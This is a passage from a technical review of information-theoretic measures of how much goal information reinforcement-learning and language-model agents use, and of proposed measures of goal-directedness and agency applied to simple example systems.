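InfoBot needs someone to supply goals and rewards. *IR-VIC* (Modhe, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2019) removed this requirement by letting the agent invent its own behaviours. At the start of each run, the agent draws a number, Ω, and follows the behaviour it has learned for that number. *IR-VIC* calls Ω an option, although the behaviour lasts a fixed 30 steps instead of having a stopping rule.

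A second network takes the first and last states of the run, W_0 and W_f, and estimates the probability that the agent was following each option. The agent's reward is log(q/p), where q is the estimate for the option it actually followed and p is the probability with which it drew that option. With four equally likely options, the reward is 2 bits if the network identifies the option with certainty, and 0 if it does no better than guessing. The agent therefore learns options that lead to recognisably different final states. The average reward is a lower bound on I(Ω;W_f|W_0), the information that the final state gives about the option when the first state is known.

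The full objective subtracts the option information in the actions:

average log(q/p) − λ Σ I(Ω;A_t|W_t,W_0)

The agent estimates each term in the sum over time steps with an encoder and a fixed normal distribution, as in InfoBot, and gets a small bonus for varying its actions. States where the option information stays high despite the penalty serve as subgoals.

Modhe and colleagues prove that

I(Ω;W_f|W_0) ≤ Σ I(Ω;A_t|W_t,W_0)

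The option can affect the final state only through the state and action just before it, so that state and action together contain at least as much information about the option as the final state does. By the chain rule, this information is the sum of what the earlier state contains and what the action adds. Repeating the argument for each earlier state, back to the start, leaves one term for each action. The starting state contains no information about the option because the agent draws the option independently of that state.

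If the agent's final location gives 2 bits of information about the option, the agent must therefore have used at least 2 bits of option information along the way. The total may be much higher, as with the courier and the three gates, because the sum includes the same information again each time an action uses it.

The theorem also explains why λ has to be small. The average reward can't exceed I(Ω;W_f|W_0), which can't exceed the sum in the penalty. With λ = 1, the two main terms of the objective therefore add up to 0 at best, and an agent that ignores its option also gets 0. In the simulations, some agents trained with λ = 1 learned no options, and λ = 0.01 worked best.

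Modhe and colleagues call the information on the left-hand side empowerment. Strictly, empowerment is the most information that any choice of behaviours could achieve, but the theorem bounds only the information that the current options achieve. *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (2026) shows the difference with a small example. An agent can move to either of two states, so its empowerment is 1 bit. If its goal is equally likely to be either of those states or its current one, the final state contains at most 0.92 bits of information about the goal, because two of the three goals must share an outcome.

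A decoder that remembers earlier observations may be able to infer the option from the route so far, without using the code. Modhe and colleagues treat this as a leak and give a memory of past states only to the encoder. If the decoder had a memory too, the code would need to carry only what can't be inferred from the agent's past, which is closer to new goal information than to the total.

### How the two methods compare

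InfoBot's code was not public, so Modhe and colleagues wrote their own version of it. They trained both encoders in worlds with two rooms and used them to guide exploration in larger ones. The table gives success rates with standard errors.

| Exploration bonus | Five small rooms | Six large rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Option information (IR-VIC) | 99.4% ± 0.2 | 92.9% ± 1.2 |
| Goal information (InfoBot) | 79.1% ± 11.6 | 90.9% ± 1.2 |
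| Rarely visited states | 99.7% ± 0.1 | 86.8% ± 2.2 |
| Untrained encoder | 98.8% ± 0.7 | 79.5% ± 5.2 |
| Corners and doorways, chosen by hand | not tested | 85.9% ± 3.0 |

In the large rooms, IR-VIC's lead over InfoBot is only 2 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. IR-VIC therefore did about as well as InfoBot without being given goals during its first stage of training. The 2020 conference version of Modhe and colleagues' paper gives InfoBot's result in the large rooms as 9.9%, which is almost certainly a misprint, since its text describes InfoBot as following IR-VIC closely.

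Rewarding rarely visited states worked in almost every run with five small rooms, although this count-based approach had failed completely in InfoBot's own tests. Modhe and colleagues trained all their agents for about ten times as many steps, so InfoBot's large advantage in 2019 may reflect faster learning, and counting may catch up with more training. Decision states seem to help in the large rooms, but the gain over counting there is 4 to 6 percentage points, compared with 85 in the original comparison.

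### Default policies

As the previous section showed, goal information is also the average divergence between the agent's policy and its habit. Goyal and colleagues call this habit a default policy, which the agent would follow if it didn't know its goal. The penalty encourages the agent to keep to its default unless departing brings enough extra reward.

Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019), in *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL*, build this default policy as a separate network. It learns to imitate the agent but doesn't see the goal, so it can learn only what the agent does on average. Meanwhile, the agent pays a penalty for departing from it:

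KL[π(a|w,g) ‖ π₀(a|w)]

Here π₀ is the learned default policy. This method compares the action probabilities directly, so it needs no code Z. The average penalty is again an upper bound on goal information, and the error is the divergence between the agent's true habit and π₀. This error shrinks as the default network learns to imitate the agent more accurately.

The bound holds only if the default policy does not receive the goal as input. If it did, it could copy the agent exactly, and the penalty would be 0 however much goal information the agent used. A fixed default policy can instead overestimate goal information. Many methods use a default that gives every action the same probability. In a task with 648 possible actions, an agent that always took the same action would then be 9.3 bits away from its default, even though it ignored its goal.

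Galashov and colleagues tested learned default policies on simulated bodies, including a four-legged one and a humanoid with 21 actuators. In most tests, the default policy received only information about the body, such as joint angles. The default policy sped up learning considerably when the body was complex and rewards were rare, but made little or no difference otherwise. Galashov and colleagues suggest that there are few habits to learn with a simple body, and that frequent rewards already give the agent enough guidance.

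For a four-legged agent walking from target to target, the penalty was low between targets and rose sharply near them, where the agent had to stop and turn. These peaks resemble decision states, but the penalty includes information about the agent's position as well as its goal, because the default policy lacked information about where the agent was relative to the target.

The approach builds on the shared policy of Teh and colleagues. Strouse and colleagues used the same penalty but didn't need a code or a second network, because their games had few enough goals to average over.

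### Agents that use too little goal information

Agents that learn from recorded behaviour often ignore their goals. Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 therefore tries to make them use more goal information, whereas InfoBot aims to make agents use less.

Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, identify one cause as hindsight relabelling, which treats a later state in a recorded run as if it had been the goal. They prove that the mutual information between an action and the relabelled goal, given the current state, can't increase as the goal is taken from further in the future. It falls when different routes lead to the same state.

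Suppose a robot has to move three objects and the recorded runs contain every order equally often. If the relabelled goal is the state after one move, it identifies the object the robot moved first, which is 1.58 bits of information. If the goal is the state after two moves, the robot could have moved either of two objects first, so the goal provides 0.58 bits. The state after all three moves is the same for every order, so it provides 0 bits.

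Zhou and colleagues also derive a limit on how far a trained policy π* can be from a policy b that ignores the goal:

E[D(π*,b)²] ≤ E[Δ²]/(8α²) + I(G;A|W)

D is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of actions. Δ is the largest difference in estimated value between actions, and α sets how weakly the policy responds to such differences. An agent that only imitates recorded actions doesn't use estimated values, so it depends entirely on the information term. If that term is close to 0, the agent ignores its goal.

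To test this, Zhou and colleagues trained agents on relabelled goals at various distances, then gave them a series of nearby subgoals from a perfect planner, so that the test was equally hard for all of them. Agents that learned only by imitation did much worse if they had trained on distant goals, but the effect was smaller for agents that also learned from rewards.

These results are consistent with InfoBot's. An InfoBot agent gives up goal information only where doing so loses little reward. In the example with three objects, an imitating agent is right to ignore the final arrangement when it chooses the first object, because any order works. Performance suffers when the network generalizes this behavior to nearby goals for which the first move matters.

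Zhou and colleagues measure this effect by how much a small change in the goal alters the network's output. They state that this is not an estimate of I(G;A|W). The measure covers only small changes. Two very different goals may require different actions even if small changes to either goal barely affect the output. Training agents to match the sensitivity of a policy that had learned only from nearby goals improved performance across a set of 16 environments.

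Robots that follow written instructions can learn to ignore them. *LangForce* (2026) points out that the information a robot's action carries about the instruction, given the camera image, can't exceed the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. If every kitchen in the training data comes with the instruction to open the drawer, the robot can learn to open drawers in kitchens without reading the instruction. *CAST* (2025) tries to raise the information actions carry about instructions by adding counterfactual labels that pair similar observations with different instructions. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) argues that because this information is small, a small part of the network can handle the instruction. But in biased data, a low value reflects which instructions the researchers recorded, and the robot may need more information to follow other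 instructions.

No published work seems to estimate, in bits, how much goal information a language-model agent uses. The closest work measures behaviour. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced the task description with "xxxx" partway through the task and told the agents they could ask for clarification. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol still took an ordinary action in 81% of responses in a simulated household and 95% in an online shop, but only 37% in a set of science tasks. In the household, the rate was 99.7% when the situation suggested an obvious next step and 28.9% when it left a choice open.

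An agent can be right to act without a task description, since the next step may be the same for every likely task. A second test by Liu and colleagues is more informative because it replaced the original task with one for which the recorded next action was wrong. As models were fine-tuned on recorded runs, they generally became more likely to take the recorded action anyway. One model correctly restated that two phones belonged in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. The models' attention to the words of the task also fell as training went on.

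Penalizing Qwen3-8B when its predictions became less sensitive to the task raised its success rate on unfamiliar tasks from 42.5% to 47.6%. Another recent paper, *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025), estimates the mutual information between an agent's actions and later states. This quantity measures how much the agent influences its surroundings, whatever its goal.

Tests that replace the task could also provide an estimate in bits. Suppose an agent takes the recorded action 90% of the time under the original task and 30% of the time under the replacement, where that action is wrong. If both tasks are equally likely, whether the agent takes that action contains about 0.30 bit of goal information, compared with 1 bit for an agent that always acts correctly. Which action the agent takes may contain more. With only two tasks, one can calculate the habit directly, so this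 estimate needs neither an encoder nor a learned default policy.

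## What the measures can show about an agent's goals

If an agent changes its action when someone changes its task, the action contains information about the task. One might go further and conclude that the agent is pursuing the task, or that an agent with 2 bits of goal information per action is more goal-directed than an agent with 1 bit. Neither conclusion follows, as four simple systems show:

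- A thermostat turns a heater on below 20 degrees and off above 20. Its target never changes.
- A random agent in the hall with two doors tosses a fair coin to choose one, whatever its goal.
- A navigator in the same hall has to reach one of two equally likely rooms and always takes the door that leads there.
- A label device raises its left arm when someone shows it a red card and its right arm when the card is blue. The two colours are equally likely, and raising an arm achieves nothing.

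The thermostat and the random agent both have 0 bits of goal information, so the measure can't distinguish a thermostat that keeps a room warm from an agent that tosses a coin. The navigator has 1 bit, and so does the label device if the colour of the card counts as the goal. In that case, the measure also can't distinguish the navigator from the label device, which has no purpose.

The thermostat has 0 bits of relevant goal information because it has only one goal. Suppose it has a dial, which its owner sets to 18 or 22 degrees equally often. When the room is at 20 degrees, the thermostat heats for one setting and not for the other, so its action contains 1 bit of goal information. At 15 or 25 degrees, it does the same thing for both settings, so its action contains 0 bits. If the owner tapes the dial in place, its action contains 0 bits at every temperature, although the sensor and switch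 work as before.

The number therefore describes the thermostat together with a set of possible goals. Before calculating it, someone has to choose that set, the probability of each goal, and the list of actions, all of which affect the result. One can't use goal information to discover from an unfamiliar system's behaviour whether it has goals.

### From information to pursuit

A correlation between actions and goals doesn't show that the goals influence the actions. Suppose an observer doesn't know the random agent's goal and assumes it was the room the agent ended up in, as in hindsight relabelling. The agent's choice of door then always matches its supposed goal, and I(G;A|W) is 1 bit. But the coin determined the choice of door, which then determined the supposed goal.

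A common cause can also make an agent's actions seem to depend on its goal. Suppose a courier goes left every Monday and right every Tuesday out of habit, and the parcels happen to be for the office on that side each day. If the records don't include the day, the courier's route seems to contain 1 bit of information about the destination. But the courier would still go left on Monday if the dispatcher swapped the parcels, so the destination doesn't affect the route.

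To rule out both explanations, an experimenter has to choose the goal at random before the agent acts. In a given state w, the information is then

Σ p(g) Σ P(a|w,do(g)) log [P(a|w,do(g))/p(a|w)]

where do(g) means that the experimenter sets the goal to g, and p(a|w) is the average over the goals set in this way. The random agent and the courier both have 0 bits by this formula. In van Dijk's model, no arrow points to the goal, so setting a goal and observing it lead to the same action probabilities. Recordings of a real animal may not satisfy this assumption.

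An action can depend on the goal without helping to achieve it. A contrary navigator that always takes the wrong door also has 1 bit of goal information, because its action depends on its destination just as reliably. Telling the two navigators apart requires measuring how often they arrive. Relevant goal information accounts for success because its definition sets a minimum expected utility, but I(G;A|W) computed from observed behaviour doesn't.

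Adding utility still doesn't exclude the label device. A reward function can give 1 for raising the left arm after a red card and the right arm after a blue one, and the device then performs perfectly. *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* discusses a general form of this argument by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. Any behaviour is optimal under a utility function that gives 1 to exactly what the system does and 0 to everything else. The review concludes that an account of goals can't count every utility function as a goal. Van Dijk's definition has no such restriction, because it counts any index that selects a reward function as a goal.

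The number of bits also does not measure how strongly an agent pursues its goal. In the earlier example with five goals, four policies reached every goal equally fast but used between 0.55 and 0.97 bit. If more bits meant more goal-directedness, the policy that used 0.97 bit would count as the most goal-directed, even though it was no faster than the others. Persistence may not affect the number either. Suppose two navigators find that the door they need is stuck, and one gives up while the other fetches a crowbar. Fetching the crowbar is the right action whichever door is stuck, so it contains no information about the destination.

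### Explaining behaviour by a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behavior. This is one way to limit which reward functions count. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) use this idea to calculate the probability that a system is an agent. Their method needs a recorded path, a list of possible goals, a list of possible mechanical rules, and prior probabilities for the goals and rules. It calculates how probable the path is if the system is an agent with one of the goals, and how probable it is if the system is a "device" that follows one of the rules. It then applies Bayes' rule, starting from even odds between agent and device.

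One test compared agent and device descriptions of movement on a grid containing four coloured balloons. An agent heads for one of the balloons and makes the best move except for some proportion of errors. A device chooses its move based only on its previous move and the kind of cell in front of it. A straight run to a balloon was about 940 times as probable under the agent descriptions as under the device descriptions. The test also classified an indirect path, which took 66 steps instead of 36, as an agent's. It classified running in circles and turning at every wall as a device's behaviour, with a probability that rounded to 1.00.

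The method assigned a 100-step random walk a 0.92 probability of coming from a device. Neither description predicted the walk well, but the method has only those two options. Orseau and colleagues discuss the thermostat without testing it and consider it borderline, because "start heating if it's too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions. They don't consider a label device, but the method should classify it as a device, because its rule is so short that a goal could hardly explain its behaviour better.

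This method also depends on which goals the observer supplies. In one test, the system headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The agent description predicted this path much worse than the device description when it assumed a single fixed goal, but much better when it allowed the agent to switch goals along the way.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also ask how well a goal predicts behaviour, but compare it with random choice instead of a mechanism. They take a utility function and consider all the softmax policies for it, from random to optimal. For a single decision, their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is

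MEG = max over β of the average of log [π_β(a|w) / (1/n)]

where π_β is the softmax policy with trade-off parameter β, n is the number of actions, and the average is over what the system actually does. In a longer task, one adds up the terms for all the decisions. If a mouse can go left or right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, its MEG is 0.28 bit. If it always goes towards the cheese, it's 1 bit, the maximum for two actions.

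With the cheese equally likely to be on either side, and its side treated as the goal, the mouse's goal information is also 0.28 bit or 1 bit. The reason is that the two measures are closely related. If a softmax policy predicts the behaviour exactly, and the utility function takes the goal into account,

MEG = I(G;A|W) + log n − H(A|W)

The last two terms measure how far the agent's habit is from choosing all actions equally often. Goal information compares the agent's behaviour with its own habit, whereas MEG compares it with random choice. The thermostat's habit in each state is to do exactly what its one goal requires, so its goal information is 0 but its MEG is 1 bit, the maximum. (If no softmax policy fits exactly, MEG is lower than the right-hand side.)

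The random agent has a MEG of 0. The navigator gets the maximum only if the utility function depends on both its instruction and the room it goes to. If the function depends only on the room, the navigator scores 0 because it goes to both rooms equally often. The label device gets the maximum if the utility function can depend on the card and the arm, and 0 if the function depends only on things the device can't affect. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed with respect to its own actions, so the score depends heavily on the choice of variables.

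MEG doesn't measure strength of pursuit either. In one experiment, an agent always followed an optimal policy for reaching a goal region on a grid while avoiding a cliff. Its MEG fell from 37.8 to 16.8 when the region grew from one square to three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. A larger region is easier to reach by accident, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. The contrary navigator also gets the maximum, because MEG allows β to be negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such systems a negative score.

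### Whether the system adapts

A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the flow of water as well as anything designed for the purpose. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this example against methods that consider only what a system does. The paper defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The rock isn't an agent by this definition, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

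Their method therefore needs experiments in which someone changes how the world works and the system can learn about the change. For example, a mouse stands between two squares on ice and slips in the wrong direction a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so the mouse gets it 70% of the time by going right. If the experimenters start putting the cheese on the left more often than on the right, and the mouse learns this over repeated trials and starts going left, it counts as an agent.

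Such experiments can also separate the goal from the means. The mouse should respond to changes in the ice because they affect where it ends up. But if the experimenters give it cheese regardless of its position, it no longer has a reason to care about the ice. If it then stops responding, its position was only a means of getting cheese. The experimenters can therefore identify the goal without naming it beforehand, as long as it is among the variables they chose to include.

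The approach distinguishes the navigator from the label device. If someone swaps the rooms behind the two doors and tells the navigator, it takes the other door. If the label device's arms ring two bells and someone swaps the bells, the device still raises its left arm for red. One could measure this difference in bits as I(M;A|G,W), where M is the arrangement of the rooms or bells. If both arrangements are equally likely, this quantity is 1 bit for the navigator and 0 for the label device.

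A slightly more complicated device could still pass this test by reading a second card that shows how the bells are arranged and switching arms accordingly. Kenton and colleagues have a further condition that this device would fail. When an experimenter disconnects the arms from the bells, an agent has no reason to keep responding to the arrangement, but this device still switches arms whenever the second card changes. The condition assumes that an agent never switches between equally good policies without a reason.

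Whether they count the thermostat as an agent depends on where one draws its boundary. An existing thermostat would carry on as before if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, so it isn't an agent on its own. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. The same applies to most reinforcement learning systems. Van Dijk's navigators follow a fixed table of probabilities, so they aren't agents on their own, but the algorithm that computed the table would produce a different one for a different building. The random agent doesn't adapt to anything.

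MacDermott and colleagues object that the result depends on which variables the modeller labels as mechanisms, meaning variables that describe how the world works instead of what happens on one occasion. A modeller can draw the same mouse and cheese with or without these labels, but the method finds an agent only with them. They also prefer to treat agency as a matter of degree instead of a yes-or-no question. They accept, however, that MEG can be misleading when conditions change, and suggest that experiments like those of Kenton and colleagues may help separate true goals from spurious ones.

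### Measures that assume no goal

Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2026), in *The structure of intentional action*, try to recognise intentional action from a record of events and actions alone, without specifying any goal. They combine five quantities, based on research in neuroscience:

- conflict: how uncertain the action is, given the current events
- control: how far events made the action less likely than usual, although the agent took it anyway
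- memory: how much information past actions give about the next one
- endogeny: how little information any single event gives about the next action
- complexity: how much information events give about the action only in combination

An action is more likely to be intentional if it ranks high on all five measures. Pandžić and colleagues predict that a random agent will have high conflict but little or none of the other four, and that a simple reflex will rank low on all five. They expect an agent that plans with a model of the world to have medium conflict and rank high on the rest. They acknowledge that the framework has not been validated empirically.

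The thermostat and the label device are reflexes, so they should rank low. The navigator's result depends on when it learns its destination, even though it uses the goal in the same way in both cases. If a screen in the hall displays the destination, this single event determines the action, so conflict and endogeny are both low. If someone told the navigator its destination before it entered, nothing in the hall predicts which door it will take, so both are high.

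The formula also implies that a random agent should have the highest possible endogeny, because its actions are independent of every event, yet the predictions give it a low value. The framework therefore needs some correction before anyone tests it.

The table compares the measures. An asterisk marks results that follow from a definition but that the paper itself doesn't give.

| Measure | Thermostat | Random agent | Navigator | Label device |
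|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal information | 0* | 0* | 1 bit* | 1 bit* |
| Orseau and colleagues | Borderline | Device | Agent | Device* |
| Kenton and colleagues | Agent only with its design process | Not an agent* | Agent if it adapts to changes* | Not an agent* |
| MacDermott and colleagues | Maximum* | 0 | Maximum if the target includes the instruction* | Maximum or 0, depending on the target* |
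| Pandžić and colleagues | Low* | High conflict only | Depends on when it learns its destination* | Low* |

Only Kenton and colleagues' method distinguishes the navigator from the label device by what each would do if its actions had different effects. It also requires the most from the experimenter, who must be able to change those effects and let the system learn about the change.

### When the goal determines the states

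All these measures take the states of the world, or at least the events in it, as given. *States as goal-directed concepts* (Amir, Niv and Langdon, 2023) instead starts from the goal and derives the states from it. It defines a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over experiences, where an experience is a sequence of observations and actions. Two distributions that rank equally belong to the same "telic state", from the Greek word for an end or purpose, and an agent doesn't need to distinguish between them.

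For example, someone walking to a park has six routes. If they only want to get there, all six belong to one telic state. If they also want coffee on the way, *Goals and the Structure of Experience* divides the routes into two states, those that pass the café and those that don't. The second goal requires a finer distinction, even though the streets are the same.

Amir and colleagues applied the idea to rats that smelled an odour and then poked their noses into one of two wells for sugar water. One odour meant that the left well would give sugar water, another that the right well would, and a third that either would. In each block of trials, one well gave a larger amount or gave it sooner. The researchers assumed that a rat's goal was a weighted sum of three differences: large minus small amounts, short minus long delays, and right minus left pokes. They then looked for the weights that best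 fitted each rat's behaviour, requiring the squares of the weights to add up to 1.

This procedure finds a goal for any behaviour, even random choices. If m is the vector of a rat's three average differences per trial, the best weights are m divided by its length, and the fit equals that length, which can't be negative. The researchers therefore compared the rats with simulated animals that met the same odours and rewards but picked wells at random. The rats had significantly larger weights for amount and delay than the simulated animals, but not for side. Fitting the weights also significantly improved the match for the rats, but not for the simulated animals.

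The result shows that the rats preferred larger and earlier rewards. It doesn't show that they treated experiences of equal value as the same state, which is the theory's distinctive claim. The researchers also chose the three differences, so the inferred goals could only be a mixture of these. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* suggests a more direct test, which it calls speculative. The paper predicts that the brain will represent the motivational side of two sequences differently only if the animal prefers one of them.

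The 2025 paper also proposes that an agent should choose goals whose telic states it can reach through a series of small changes to its policy, each within a limit on Kullback–Leibler divergence. In a chess opening, for example, checkmate is too far away to guide the next move, so controlling the centre is a more useful goal. An agent's limited capacity could then influence which goals it adopts, whereas relevant goal information is defined for a fixed set of goals.

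If goals do shape an agent's internal states, the W in I(G;A|W) must describe the world outside the agent, because the agent's own description of its situation may already contain the goal. In the building with two floors, an agent might represent its situation only as "my goal is on this floor" or "my goal is on the other floor". Given this internal state, knowing the goal doesn't help predict whether the agent will take the stairs. The conditional information is therefore 0, whereas it is 1 bit given the floor the agent is actually on.

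### A lower bound on processing

These objections apply to using goal information as a test of agency, but van Dijk and colleagues proposed it as the minimum information about its goal that an agent needs when its set of goals is already known. For this purpose, the results for the four systems are correct. The thermostat never has to find out which target it has, so it needs 0 bits. The label device has no purpose, but something inside it still has to carry 1 bit from the card to the arms.

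The bound also holds for observed behaviour, as long as the experimenter sets the goals. Whatever connects the goal to the action must carry at least as much information about the goal as the action does, as InfoBot's code must. This applies whether the system is a person, a robot or a pair of mechanical arms.

Having to supply a set of goals is then less of a problem, at least for artificial agents. An engineer who builds a delivery robot knows its destinations and can count how often each one comes up. But a biologist studying a foraging animal would first need separate evidence of what the animal is seeking, such as how it changes its route when a familiar path no longer leads to food.
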